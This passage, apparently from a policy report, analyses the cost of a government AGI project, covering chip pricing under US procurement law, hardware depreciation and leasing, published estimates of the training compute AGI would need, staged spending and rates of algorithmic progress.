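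Budgeting for an AGI project at these prices would be risky. The reference project has about 6 million H100-equivalents, 250 times as many as JUPITER. A discount that costs a supplier a few hundred million dollars in profit on one machine would cost it tens of billions on an order of that size.

### Why the law favours the market price

A volume discount is the simplest saving to ask for. A 10 percent discount on the $105 billion order would save $10.5 billion. But Morgan Stanley's figure of $55,000 per Rubin GPU is already a price for large cloud companies, and Nvidia says demand still exceeds supply, so it has little reason to offer a government a lower price.

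For weapons and other specialised equipment, the US government can often negotiate from the supplier's costs. On large contracts without price competition, the law normally requires suppliers to disclose their costs and certify that the figures are accurate. The law exempts commercial products, meaning types of product that companies sell to the public or to other businesses. Nvidia's accelerators clearly qualify, and would still qualify with minor modifications for a government customer. Officials can still ask what other customers paid, but this would mostly confirm the market price.

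Federal purchasing rules also steer agencies towards fixed prices for commercial products. Congress has banned contracts that set the supplier's profit as a percentage of its actual costs, because the supplier would earn more by spending more. Agencies can instead agree on a fixed fee in advance, which the law generally limits to 10 percent of the estimated cost, or 15 percent for research and development.

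"Production cost plus 15 percent" is therefore useful for estimating how much money is at stake, but an agency could not sign a contract on those terms for standard chips under current rules. The government would have to order a genuinely non-commercial product or persuade Congress to change the rules.

The DX rating that the USCC recommended would not solve this problem. It would stop the supplier from charging the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, but would not require the supplier to charge less.

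A European or multinational project would be in an even weaker position, because its members have no comparable legal power over an American company. Leicht's plan should therefore assume the full price.

### The $75 billion saving

At a gross margin of 75 percent, $105 billion of equipment costs Nvidia $26.25 billion to produce. A 15 percent markup on that would bring the price to $30.2 billion. This would save $74.8 billion and reduce the five-year cost of the reference project from $230 billion to about $155 billion.

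The main objection is that only part of the gross margin is profit. The rest pays for designing the chips, writing the software that runs on them and managing the company. A supplier paid only its production costs plus a small fee would have less money to develop the next generation of chips, which the same government would rely on for later purchases.

Nvidia reported operating expenses, including research, of $9.2 billion for the October quarter, or 8 percent of revenue. The same share of a $105 billion order is $8.3 billion. If the government also paid this amount and added 15 percent to the total, the corrected price would be roughly $40 billion.

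| Terms | Price ($ billion) | Saving ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 105 | 0 |
| 10 percent discount | 94.5 | 10.5 |
| Production cost plus 15 percent | 30.2 | 74.8 |
| Production cost and operating expenses, plus 15 percent | 39.8 | 65.2 |

So current research spending accounts for only a small part of the margin. In the same quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, about three times its operating expenses.

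Future supply is a more serious concern. Nvidia has committed to $390 billion of purchases from its suppliers, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and may pay some of them in advance to help them expand. It can take that risk because it expects to sell the chips at a large profit. If the government bought a large share of its chips at cost, Nvidia might order less. The government could offer to guarantee the purchases, but would then bear the loss if it later needed fewer chips.

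While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia could sell the same equipment to cloud companies for $105 billion, so it would have no commercial reason to accept $30 billion. The $75 billion saving would come almost entirely from its shareholders. The US government's net saving would be smaller because it taxes company profits. If the full $75 billion would otherwise have been taxed at the federal rate of 21 percent, the Treasury would lose about $16 billion in revenue, leaving a net saving of about $59 billion.

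An order at market prices, by contrast, could push those prices up. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the October quarter, so the $105 billion order would equal nearly three months of sales. Spread over five years, it would be about 5 percent of sales at the current rate and might have little effect on prices. Buying everything within a year would take about a quarter of that year's sales. If that raised prices by 10 percent, the project would pay $10.5 billion more, and private buyers would pay more too.

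### Buying Google's chips or designing new ones

Competition between suppliers could save money without any change in the law. If Ironwood did 50 percent more work per dollar across the whole project, it could replace $105 billion of Nvidia equipment for $70 billion. That is close to a best case, because 50 percent was the upper end of the SemiAnalysis results and applied to inference. The project's researchers would also have to adapt their software to Ironwood.

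A government could in principle save more by designing its own chip. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates that owning and running an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03 an hour, or about $9,000 a year, and that an outside customer pays more because the price includes the seller's margin. On Epoch AI's figures, Google's older TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as a GB300 if the TPU is priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

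Google reached those costs after several generations of chips, and it has large, steady workloads to run on them. Bajarin (2026) argues in *Gigawattonomics* that such steady workloads make custom chips worthwhile. Writing the software, moving developers to it and running the chips below capacity at first can use up much of the saving. An AGI project would also have large workloads, but they probably wouldn't be steady, because its researchers would keep changing their methods.

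A new design team would also need years to produce its first chip in volume, so the project would have to buy other companies' accelerators in the meantime. Even with its own chip, the project would pay outside manufacturers' margins. Google, for example, still relies on Broadcom and MediaTek for parts of the design work and on TSMC for manufacturing and packaging.

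## How long the hardware lasts and how its cost is counted

Suppose a project buys $100 billion of hardware that lasts four years, then uses all of it for 100 days to train one model. The training run takes up 100 of the hardware's 1,460 days, so its amortized cost is about $6.8 billion. Someone could truthfully quote either $100 billion or $6.8 billion as the cost of the model.

The run would cost $9.1 billion if the chips had a useful life of three years, and $4.6 billion if it were six. Useful life affects the purchase budget only if the project outlasts its chips and has to buy more.

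### Two ways to charge for a training run

Cottier and colleagues used two methods to estimate what frontier models cost to train. The first, for developers that own their hardware, counts the value that chips lose during a training run as the cost of the run. It assumes that chips lose about 28 percent of their value each year as newer ones offer more computing per dollar. By this method, a 100-day run on $100 billion of new hardware would cost $8.8 billion. That is more than $6.8 billion because chips lose the most value when they are new. The same run would cost $6.4 billion if it started when the hardware was a year old.

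The formula roughly reproduces the 20-fold gap between the $800 million price of GPT-4's hardware and the $40 million cost of the training run, including energy. GPT-4's A100 chips went on sale in 2020, nearly two years before training began, and the formula lowers the hardware's value over that period to about $455 million. The 95-day run used up 8.4 percent of that value, or $38 million, which leaves about $2 million for electricity.

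The $40 million excludes the value the chips lost before training started. On new chips, the same run would have cost about $67 million before electricity.

The second method multiplies the hours the chips ran by the hourly price of renting them from a cloud company. It usually gives twice the figure of the first method, which would put GPT-4 near $80 million. Cottier and colleagues prefer the first method for frontier models, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private discounts. Both methods cover only the final training run. When Cottier and colleagues include experiments and other development work, they put GPT-4's amortized hardware cost at $90 million.

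In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner calls it a mistake to quote only the rental cost of a run, partly because a developer also needs the cluster for trial runs, failed runs and other models. He is right in the case of a government starting with no hardware, which would have to raise more than the rental cost. Once the machines exist, amortized cost is more useful for deciding whether one more run is worth the computing time.

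### Which measure each estimate uses

The main AGI estimates count purchases, and some add several years of running costs. The last column of the table shows what 100 days would cost if the hardware lasted four years.

| Estimate | What the total covers | Price of hardware | 100 days' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Purchase of a whole cluster | $1 trillion | $68 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2030 run | Purchase of hardware | $200 billion | $14 billion |
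| Berg and Ho | Three years of spending, 80 percent of it on hardware | $586 billion | $40 billion |
| Juijn and colleagues | Purchases plus three years of energy, staff and operations | €18 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Leicht | Purchases, staff, subsidies and other costs over four years | $275–300 billion | $19–21 billion |

Aschenbrenner's and Leicht's hardware figures include buildings, which last much longer than four years, so their values in the last column are somewhat too high. MacAskill's $1 trillion figure for a training run makes sense only as the price of a cluster, because as an amortized cost it would imply nearly $15 trillion of hardware.

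Berg and Ho value the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion after depreciation, which counts a two-year-old chip at half its original price. Such a chip still computes as fast as it did when new, so the figure probably understates how much computing power the government could take over.

### When a chip stops being useful

The best public chip failure rate in Cottier and colleagues' paper comes from BLOOM, an open language model. It was trained on 384 A100s, with one or two failures a week. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted at least 3.7 years. Cottier and colleagues left failures out of their cost model because they expected Nvidia to repair or replace faulty chips under warranty. However, this failure rate is from a single small cluster of older chips, and a government would need to check its own warranty terms.

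A cluster can train leading models for a much shorter time than its chips keep working. Colossus 1 was the largest cluster in September 2024, but two years later Colossus 2 had almost 15 times as much computing power. Even if all of Colossus 1's chips still worked, a developer using only those chips would be far behind.

A chip's economic life lasts as long as it earns more than it costs to run. An H100 with its share of cooling and networking draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 10 cents an hour at $70 per megawatt-hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, the price could fall by 95 percent and still cover the electricity. Maintenance and staff costs would make it unprofitable somewhat sooner, but an old chip can still run models for users at a profit long after it is no longer used to train leading models.

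A power shortage can shorten a chip's economic life. Rubin chips do about twice as much work per gigawatt as Blackwell chips, so an owner who cannot get more power may replace Blackwell chips that are still profitable.

Recent evidence on older chips is mixed. Oracle says it has been renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20 percent above the original price. But Microsoft stopped renting older Nvidia chips from Oracle because they "no longer fit the company's specifications", according to Freedom Bunker's *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Rental prices also depend on how scarce chips are, so prices after the early 2026 rise may overstate what old chips will earn once supply catches up.

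### What companies assume

In their accounts, companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, so they have to choose a useful life. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the useful lives from the latest annual reports.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent change listed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some equipment | Some equipment cut from 6 to 5 years in January 2025 |
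| Microsoft | 2–6 years | None |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None |
| Meta | 5–5.5 years | Most servers raised to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 years in January 2023 |

Amazon had twice lengthened the life of its servers, from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* shows that these changes lowered its expenses by $3.6 billion and $3.2 billion in the years they took effect. The partial reversal in 2025 added $1.4 billion to expenses. Amazon attributed it to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026) reports that Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta's change, made on the same day as Amazon's reversal, cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion.

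None of these companies gives a separate depreciation period for GPUs. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) notes that when the companies lengthened the periods for their servers, many data centres still consisted mostly of ordinary processors. The periods in the table may therefore be a poor guide for a project that buys almost nothing but AI chips. Usvyatsky expects companies that use six years for GPUs to follow Amazon and shorten that period.

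### The dispute Michael Burry started

In late 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming that their chips last longer than they really do. He thought the chips' economic life was two to three years and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

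Nvidia disputed this in a memo to analysts. *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (Duprey, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pointed to its five-year customer contracts and to resale values of 95 percent for A100s and H100s. Both companies profit if customers believe that chips last, though a signed contract is stronger evidence than an opinion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

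Burry replied that customers' continued use of old chips does not justify a long depreciation period, because a chip can be in use and still have lost most of its economic value. He was more worried about newer chips, which he thought could become obsolete between 2026 and 2028. Fully booked A100s provide little evidence about that risk, since chips have been in short supply for as long as A100s have been in use. In November 2026, Duprey's *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* nevertheless judged that the prices renters were paying for older chips had weakened Burry's case.

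Cooper thinks the companies' depreciation periods are probably reasonable. Under accounting rules, useful life is the time a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can choose different periods for the same chip. A company that chooses too long a period will eventually have to report higher depreciation or a loss.

One way to test the six-year assumption is to compare a chip's value in the accounts with the cost of buying the same computing power new, which *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) calls replacement value. The table assumes that computing power per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, a cautious rate for a whole project, or by 49 percent, Epoch AI's estimate for chips alone.

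| Age of chip | Value in accounts (six-year life) | Replacement value at 30% | Replacement value at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 83% | 77% | 67% |
| 2 years | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| 3 years | 50% | 46% | 30% |
| 4 years | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| 5 years | 17% | 27% | 14% |

At 30 percent, six years looks about right. At 49 percent, Burry has a point, because a three-year-old chip would still be on the books at 50 percent of its original price when equivalent new hardware cost only 30 percent of that price. But the chip could still earn money for years, so this does not show that its useful life is only two or three years. Keeping the six-year life but writing off more of the price in the early years would fit the numbers better.

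A government project would have no profits to inflate, so it could largely ignore the argument over accounting. It would still have to decide when to replace its chips. Alphabet spreads the cost of its hardware over six years in its accounts, but this does not mean that it trains its best models on hardware that old.

### Buying and leasing in the federal budget

The main US federal budget does not spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Before an agency can buy something, Congress has to give it budget authority, which is permission to commit the full price. The cash payments, known as outlays, may follow over several years. A news report about a purchase could therefore give either the full commitment or the much smaller amount the Treasury expects to pay in the first year.

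Leasing can reduce the budget authority an agency needs at the start. With a cancellable operating lease, it needs only enough for the first year's rent and the cancellation fee. To qualify as an operating lease, the lease generally has to leave ownership and most of the risk with the supplier, and the equipment has to be a general-purpose type that private customers also use. The lease has also traditionally had to last no more than 75 percent of the equipment's economic life. A lease that fails these tests is a capital lease, which requires budget authority up front for the present value of all the payments.

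This means the useful life of chips also affects budgeting. If they last six years, the agency can lease them for up to four and a half years. If they last only three, the limit is 27 months. A five-year lease would exceed the limit in either case.

Buying the 5-gigawatt reference project would require $200 billion for hardware and buildings, plus $6 billion for the first year's electricity and staff. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a typical gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year. Leasing at that rate would cost $42.5 billion a year, or $45.5 billion with staff. This would cut the first-year cost by more than three-quarters, but the five-year total would be $228 billion instead of $230 billion. The government would also own nothing at the end, and a cloud company might charge more than Epoch's estimate. A supplier building 5 gigawatts for a single customer would probably insist on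 a very large cancellation fee, which would raise the initial commitment again.

Leases also complicate comparisons with companies' capital spending. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data-centre buildings from 15 to 25 years. Fitzgerald reports that more of its future leases will therefore count as operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out of its capital spending. Its reported capital spending could fall even if it uses just as many data centres. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $183 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* note it filed with the SEC.

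### Replacing the reference project's chips

The reference project's $230 billion budget pays for one set of hardware. Replacing all of it once within five years at the original price would add $140 billion and bring the total to $370 billion. Each of the electricity price changes considered so far would change the total by far less.

The increase depends on what the project wants from the new chips. In the first two examples below, the project replaces its chips after three years, and computing per dollar improves by 30 percent a year. The third example uses Bernstein's 2026 price for Rubin racks.

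| Replacement | Extra cost ($ billion) | Five-year total ($ billion) | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 230 | Unchanged |
| Same computing power | 64 | 294 | Unchanged |
| Same hardware budget | 140 | 370 | 2.2 times |
| Rubin racks using the same 5 gigawatts | 207 | 437 | About 2 times |

These figures assume that the new chips fit the existing site. Rajgopal warns that they may need different buildings, power equipment and cooling.

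If the chips last four years, the project has to buy a second $140 billion set for the last year of its five-year budget. This brings the hardware cost to $280 billion, even though the second set will still have most of its value when the budget ends. Spreading the cost of each set over four years would instead give a hardware cost of $175 billion for the five years. With a six-year life, the figure would be $117 billion.

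The project might also keep its old chips for inference while it trains on new ones, which would require a second 5-gigawatt site. At the original prices, building that site after three years and powering it for the remaining two would add about $206 billion, for a total of $436 billion.

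## How much compute AGI would take

Published guesses at the compute needed to train AGI run from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and nobody knows which is right. Every cost estimate for an AGI project includes such a guess, stated or not.

For comparison, training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 5-gigawatt reference project could complete a training run of about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it used all its chips for 100 days, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization.

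### Starting from the human brain

The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra describes TAI in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. She treats the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and compares AI training with biology in six ways, which she calls anchors. All six assume the training methods of 2020.

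The lifetime anchor counts the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (32 years), that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra expected AI to learn far less efficiently than a child, so she started about a thousand times higher. The evolution anchor counts the computing done by every nervous system since the first neurons. At 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

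Three more anchors are based on a neural network somewhat larger than the brain, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thought at human speed. They differ in the horizon, which is roughly how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. With a 30-second horizon and one training example per parameter, training takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP. The genome anchor uses the same FLOP per second of thought but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome.

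The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* and the weights from Cotra.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon (up to about 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon (up to about 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
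| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

The main objection is that AI may not need to resemble a brain or repeat the brain's evolution. Even the evolution anchor may not be a safe upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that repeating evolution would also mean simulating the animals' environment, which could take much more compute.

The lifetime anchor now looks too low for Cotra's definition. If training methods have improved threefold a year, matching Grok 4's training run with 2020 methods would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times that anchor's median. Yet economic growth has not risen sharply.

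Her forecast of transformative AI around 2050 also looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, attributes this to the growth rates she used. Compute, adjusted for better methods, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. She therefore underestimated how fast developers would approach the compute requirement, but her estimate of the requirement itself may or may not have been right.

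Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research before AGI arrives. But according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson set the compute requirement by Cotra's method, which relies on a comparison with the brain, so his model provides no independent range in FLOP. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model predicts AGI in 2030 when its growth rates are updated, but that date still depends on the brain comparison.

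### Imitating a scientist

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the compute needed without comparisons to the brain. Its method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, assumes that a model is at least as competent as a scientist if an expert judge cannot tell its papers from the scientist's.

The calculation uses a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction errors shrink as it gets more parameters and data. The errors have a minimum above zero because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap between the model's errors and that minimum measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge that a machine wrote the text. Halving the gap doubles the length of text the judge needs to tell. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so the calculation also includes a "slowdown" factor for how much more text they need than a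 perfect judge.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median slowdown of 53 and a required length of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. At 21,000 tokens, the geometric mean of that range, the formula gives a requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP. Because the gap closes so slowly, a model that has to fool the judge for ten times as long needs about 3 million times as much compute. Uncertainty about these two inputs alone gives a range from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴² FLOP, with a 30 percent chance that the requirement lies outside it.

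Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, stresses that the result is an upper bound, because an AI could transform science without writing like a scientist, just as a Go program can beat every human without playing like one. Epoch AI's interactive model therefore shifts the estimates downwards, from 10³⁵ to about 10³² FLOP. A forum comment on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* gives a similar central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 methods.

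The two key inputs came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. When Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* varied them within limits that seemed reasonable, the predicted arrival date moved decades later.

### Extrapolating from what models can do

A newer method extrapolates the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time each task takes a person. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI models can do most tasks that take people seconds and are approaching tasks that take a day. It cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AI could seriously start to improve itself once it can do tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months.

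As a rough example, suppose that models can now do 8-hour tasks and that AGI must be able to do month-long tasks, or about 170 hours of work. If task length doubles every four months and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, models would reach month-long tasks in about 18 months, with nine times today's compute. No public compute estimates exist for the leading models of 2026, but extending the trend from Grok 4 suggests they used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. AGI would then require about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is just within the reference project's reach.

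However, the starting point depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy to check, AI can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than the standard measurements suggest. Twenty 8-hour days is about a month of work, so AI may already have reached the target in this example on those tasks. Test scores are even harder to extrapolate, because a model can get full marks on a test and still be unable to do the job.

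### The case that AGI is out of reach

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiply the probabilities of ten steps and get a 0.4 percent chance. Their compute argument is mostly about running AGI, not training it. They give a 16 percent chance that AGI could do a person's work for less than $25 an hour.

That low figure depends on their estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's estimate. Matching that rate would take 100,000 to 1 million H100s at full speed, compared with one H100 on Cotra's estimate. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the larger number of chips would cost $200,000 to $2 million an hour.

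Current models are much closer to Cotra's figure. A trillion-parameter model that writes 50 tokens a second uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a millionth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' lower estimate. AI already does some work that takes people hours. AGI may need more compute than current models, but a millionfold increase looks unlikely.

Their assumption about hardware is more plausible. They expected computing to become at most 100 times more cost-efficient in 15 years, or about 36 percent a year, which is close to the 30 to 35 percent a year that seems reasonable for a whole project.

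They also gave only a 40 percent chance that AI would learn jobs faster than people do, because many skills depend on slow feedback. That estimate now looks too pessimistic for software and mathematics, where developers can train a model on many automatically checked problems at once. It may still be right for jobs where nobody knows for months whether a decision was good.

Even if cheap AGI were certain, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's overall probability would rise only to 2.5 percent. Much of the remaining doubt comes from robots, chip production, regulation and the risk of war, including a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. These factors matter because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AGI to be in use across the economy. A government that only wanted AGI in its own data centres could ignore some of them. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a 47 percent chance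 of transformative AI by the same date.

### Why the target matters

How much compute a project needs also depends on what it counts as AGI. Cotra thought models trained on short tasks could automate or speed up more than 5 percent of human work, including customer service and routine coding. A model that can learn a new profession might need training on tasks that last months. Her long-horizon anchor is 100,000 times her short-horizon one. A project that aims only to automate AI research might therefore need far less compute than one that must meet the USCC's standard of surpassing the best human minds at every task.

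Some forecasters doubt that long tasks require so much training. In an online debate published with habryka, Daniel Kokotajlo puts the requirement a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate. He expects developers to train mostly on short tasks and add a small amount of training on long ones.

Pretraining compute also predicts a model's capabilities less well than it used to. Developers now improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and by letting them reason for longer before answering. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 although it probably used less training compute. Scaling laws for pretraining don't account for these gains. Both methods still cost money, since reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task and longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive.

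### What each requirement would cost

Berg and Ho estimate that an Apollo-sized budget of $732 billion would buy a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or about $61 billion per 10²⁸ FLOP. The table applies that price to other compute requirements. The third column uses the lower price per chip at OpenAI's Abilene site. At that price, the same budget would buy 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

| Training run (FLOP) | Cost at Berg and Ho's price | Cost at Abilene's price |
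|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | $6 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 10²⁸ | $61 billion | $35 billion |
| 10²⁹ | $610 billion | $350 billion |
| 10³⁰ | $6.1 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| 10³² | $610 trillion | $350 trillion |

These amounts pay for a whole project that uses its cluster for one 100-day run. Cotra assumed that no developer would spend more than 1 percent of the largest country's GDP on a training run. For the United States, that is about $300 billion, which would buy 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at Berg and Ho's price.

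Cotra's short-horizon estimate of 10³² FLOP assumes 2020 methods. At today's prices, a run of that size would cost about five years of world output, which no government could pay. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, the same result would now take about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP and cost around $840 billion.

If the reference project needed ten times the hardware, it would also need ten times the buildings and electricity. Even with the same staff, its total cost would rise from $230 billion to about $2.2 trillion.

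| Item | Reference project ($ billion) | Ten times the hardware ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and networking | 140 | 1,400 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 60 | 600 |
| Electricity | 15 | 150 |
| Staff | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 230 | 2,165 |

The larger project could complete a run of about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It would need 50 gigawatts for its computing equipment alone, more than twice the combined capacity of all the AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks.

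### Spending in stages

A government can build part of the project, set a date for reviewing the results and pay to keep the option of expanding, so it doesn't have to choose one estimate in advance.

The project should secure sites and power first, because grid connections and turbines can take years to get and keep much of their value if plans change. Chips lose value quickly, so it should buy them as late as it can. It could pay suppliers for the right to later delivery, though they may refuse or charge a lot while chips are scarce.

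Suppose the government first builds 1 gigawatt for $40 billion and pays $4 billion to reserve power and chips for another 4 gigawatts. After two years, it either builds the rest or stops. If it stops, it sells the chips for half their original price and the buildings and power equipment for three-quarters of theirs. The comparison uses the reference project's prices and assumes that the project has all 3,000 staff from the start and that there is a 40 percent chance the government builds the rest.

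| | Build 5 GW at once ($ billion) | Build 1 GW, then decide ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year cost if the project continues | 230 | 229 |
| Spending if it stops after two years | 212 | 51 |
| Money recovered from sales | 115 | 23 |
| Net cost if it stops | 97 | 28 |
| Average cost | 150 | 109 |

The staged plan saves about $42 billion on average, but it delays full computing power by two years if the project continues. Building everything at once is better only if the government would pay more than about $104 billion to avoid that delay. If the chance of the project continuing were 80 percent, that threshold would fall to $18 billion.

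The assumed resale prices may be too high, because if the government stops when AI progress has stalled, companies may be selling their chips too. If the government couldn't sell any of its chips, the average saving from the staged plan would rise to about $97 billion. The government could also rent out computing power it doesn't need, but rental prices would probably fall at the same time.

At the two-year review, the government would need a clear test for whether to expand the project. One gigawatt could complete a training run of about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and failing to produce AGI at that size would not show that a run five times larger would also fail. The government could instead predict, before the run, how well the model should do on long, realistic tasks, and expand only if the results came close to the prediction. This requires only a short-term prediction, and Epoch AI expects AI performance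 to be fairly predictable over short periods.

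## Algorithmic progress and when to spend

Each year, developers need less compute to reach a given level of AI capability, because they find better training methods and data. A government that wanted a fixed level of capability could therefore save money by waiting, but one that had to match the best private model would pay more the longer it waited, because the leading companies use the same improvements and also buy more chips.

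Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. It triples if a new method gets the same test score with a third of the compute.

### How fast methods improve

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new models and compare them. Hernandez and Brown did so in 2020 with 15 image-recognition models. They found that matching AlexNet, the best model of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, or about 1.7 times less each year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* warns that such results depend on the performance level chosen. Early models can reach an easy level with a little extra compute, which makes better algorithms look less important.

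*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares how well about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, using published results because retraining so many models would cost too much. After allowing for each model's size and training data, it finds that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, or fell almost threefold a year. The estimate covers only pretraining.

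*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one capability scale. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, then attributes the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods. The resulting estimate of progress in methods is about sixfold a year, but it depends heavily on the family used, with Llama 2 giving fourfold and Llama 3.1 giving twentyfold.

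The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the least training compute used to reach each of several test scores falls over time. The median decline across scores is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

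In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the price of running models rather than training them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Yearly improvement | Range |
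|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining to a given accuracy | About 3× | 1.8–6.4× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training to a given capability | About 6× | 1–50× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model at a given test score | About 3× | – |
| MIRI | Training to a score that another model has already reached | 16–60× | 2–200× |

The range for MIRI applies to its overall guess of 20-fold for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and arrives at about tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. It also widens the 2024 paper's range to between 1.5 and 64, after an update to the data. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still finds published rates that differ by an order of magnitude.

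### Why the estimates disagree

MIRI measures how quickly developers catch up with the frontier, which is easier than advancing it. Once a leading model exists, other developers know that its capability is possible and can train smaller models on its answers, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, the larger model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A government trying to build the first AGI would have no teacher to copy, so the catch-up rate doesn't apply to it.

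The catch-up rate is also noisy. Across test scores, MIRI's yearly figures range from about 2 to 30,000. One series starts with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less compute, although AI methods had not improved that much in a week. But the result does not depend on a few unusual models. A critic who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, but removing both left the median at 16. The critic also predicted that the compute needed for one capability level would fall roughly 13-fold over the next year, not far from MIRI's 20-fold.

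Better data accounts for part of the measured progress. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper cannot distinguish between algorithms that learn more from the same text and improvements in the text itself. This matters for a budget because OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and none of the AGI estimates includes a line item of that size for it.

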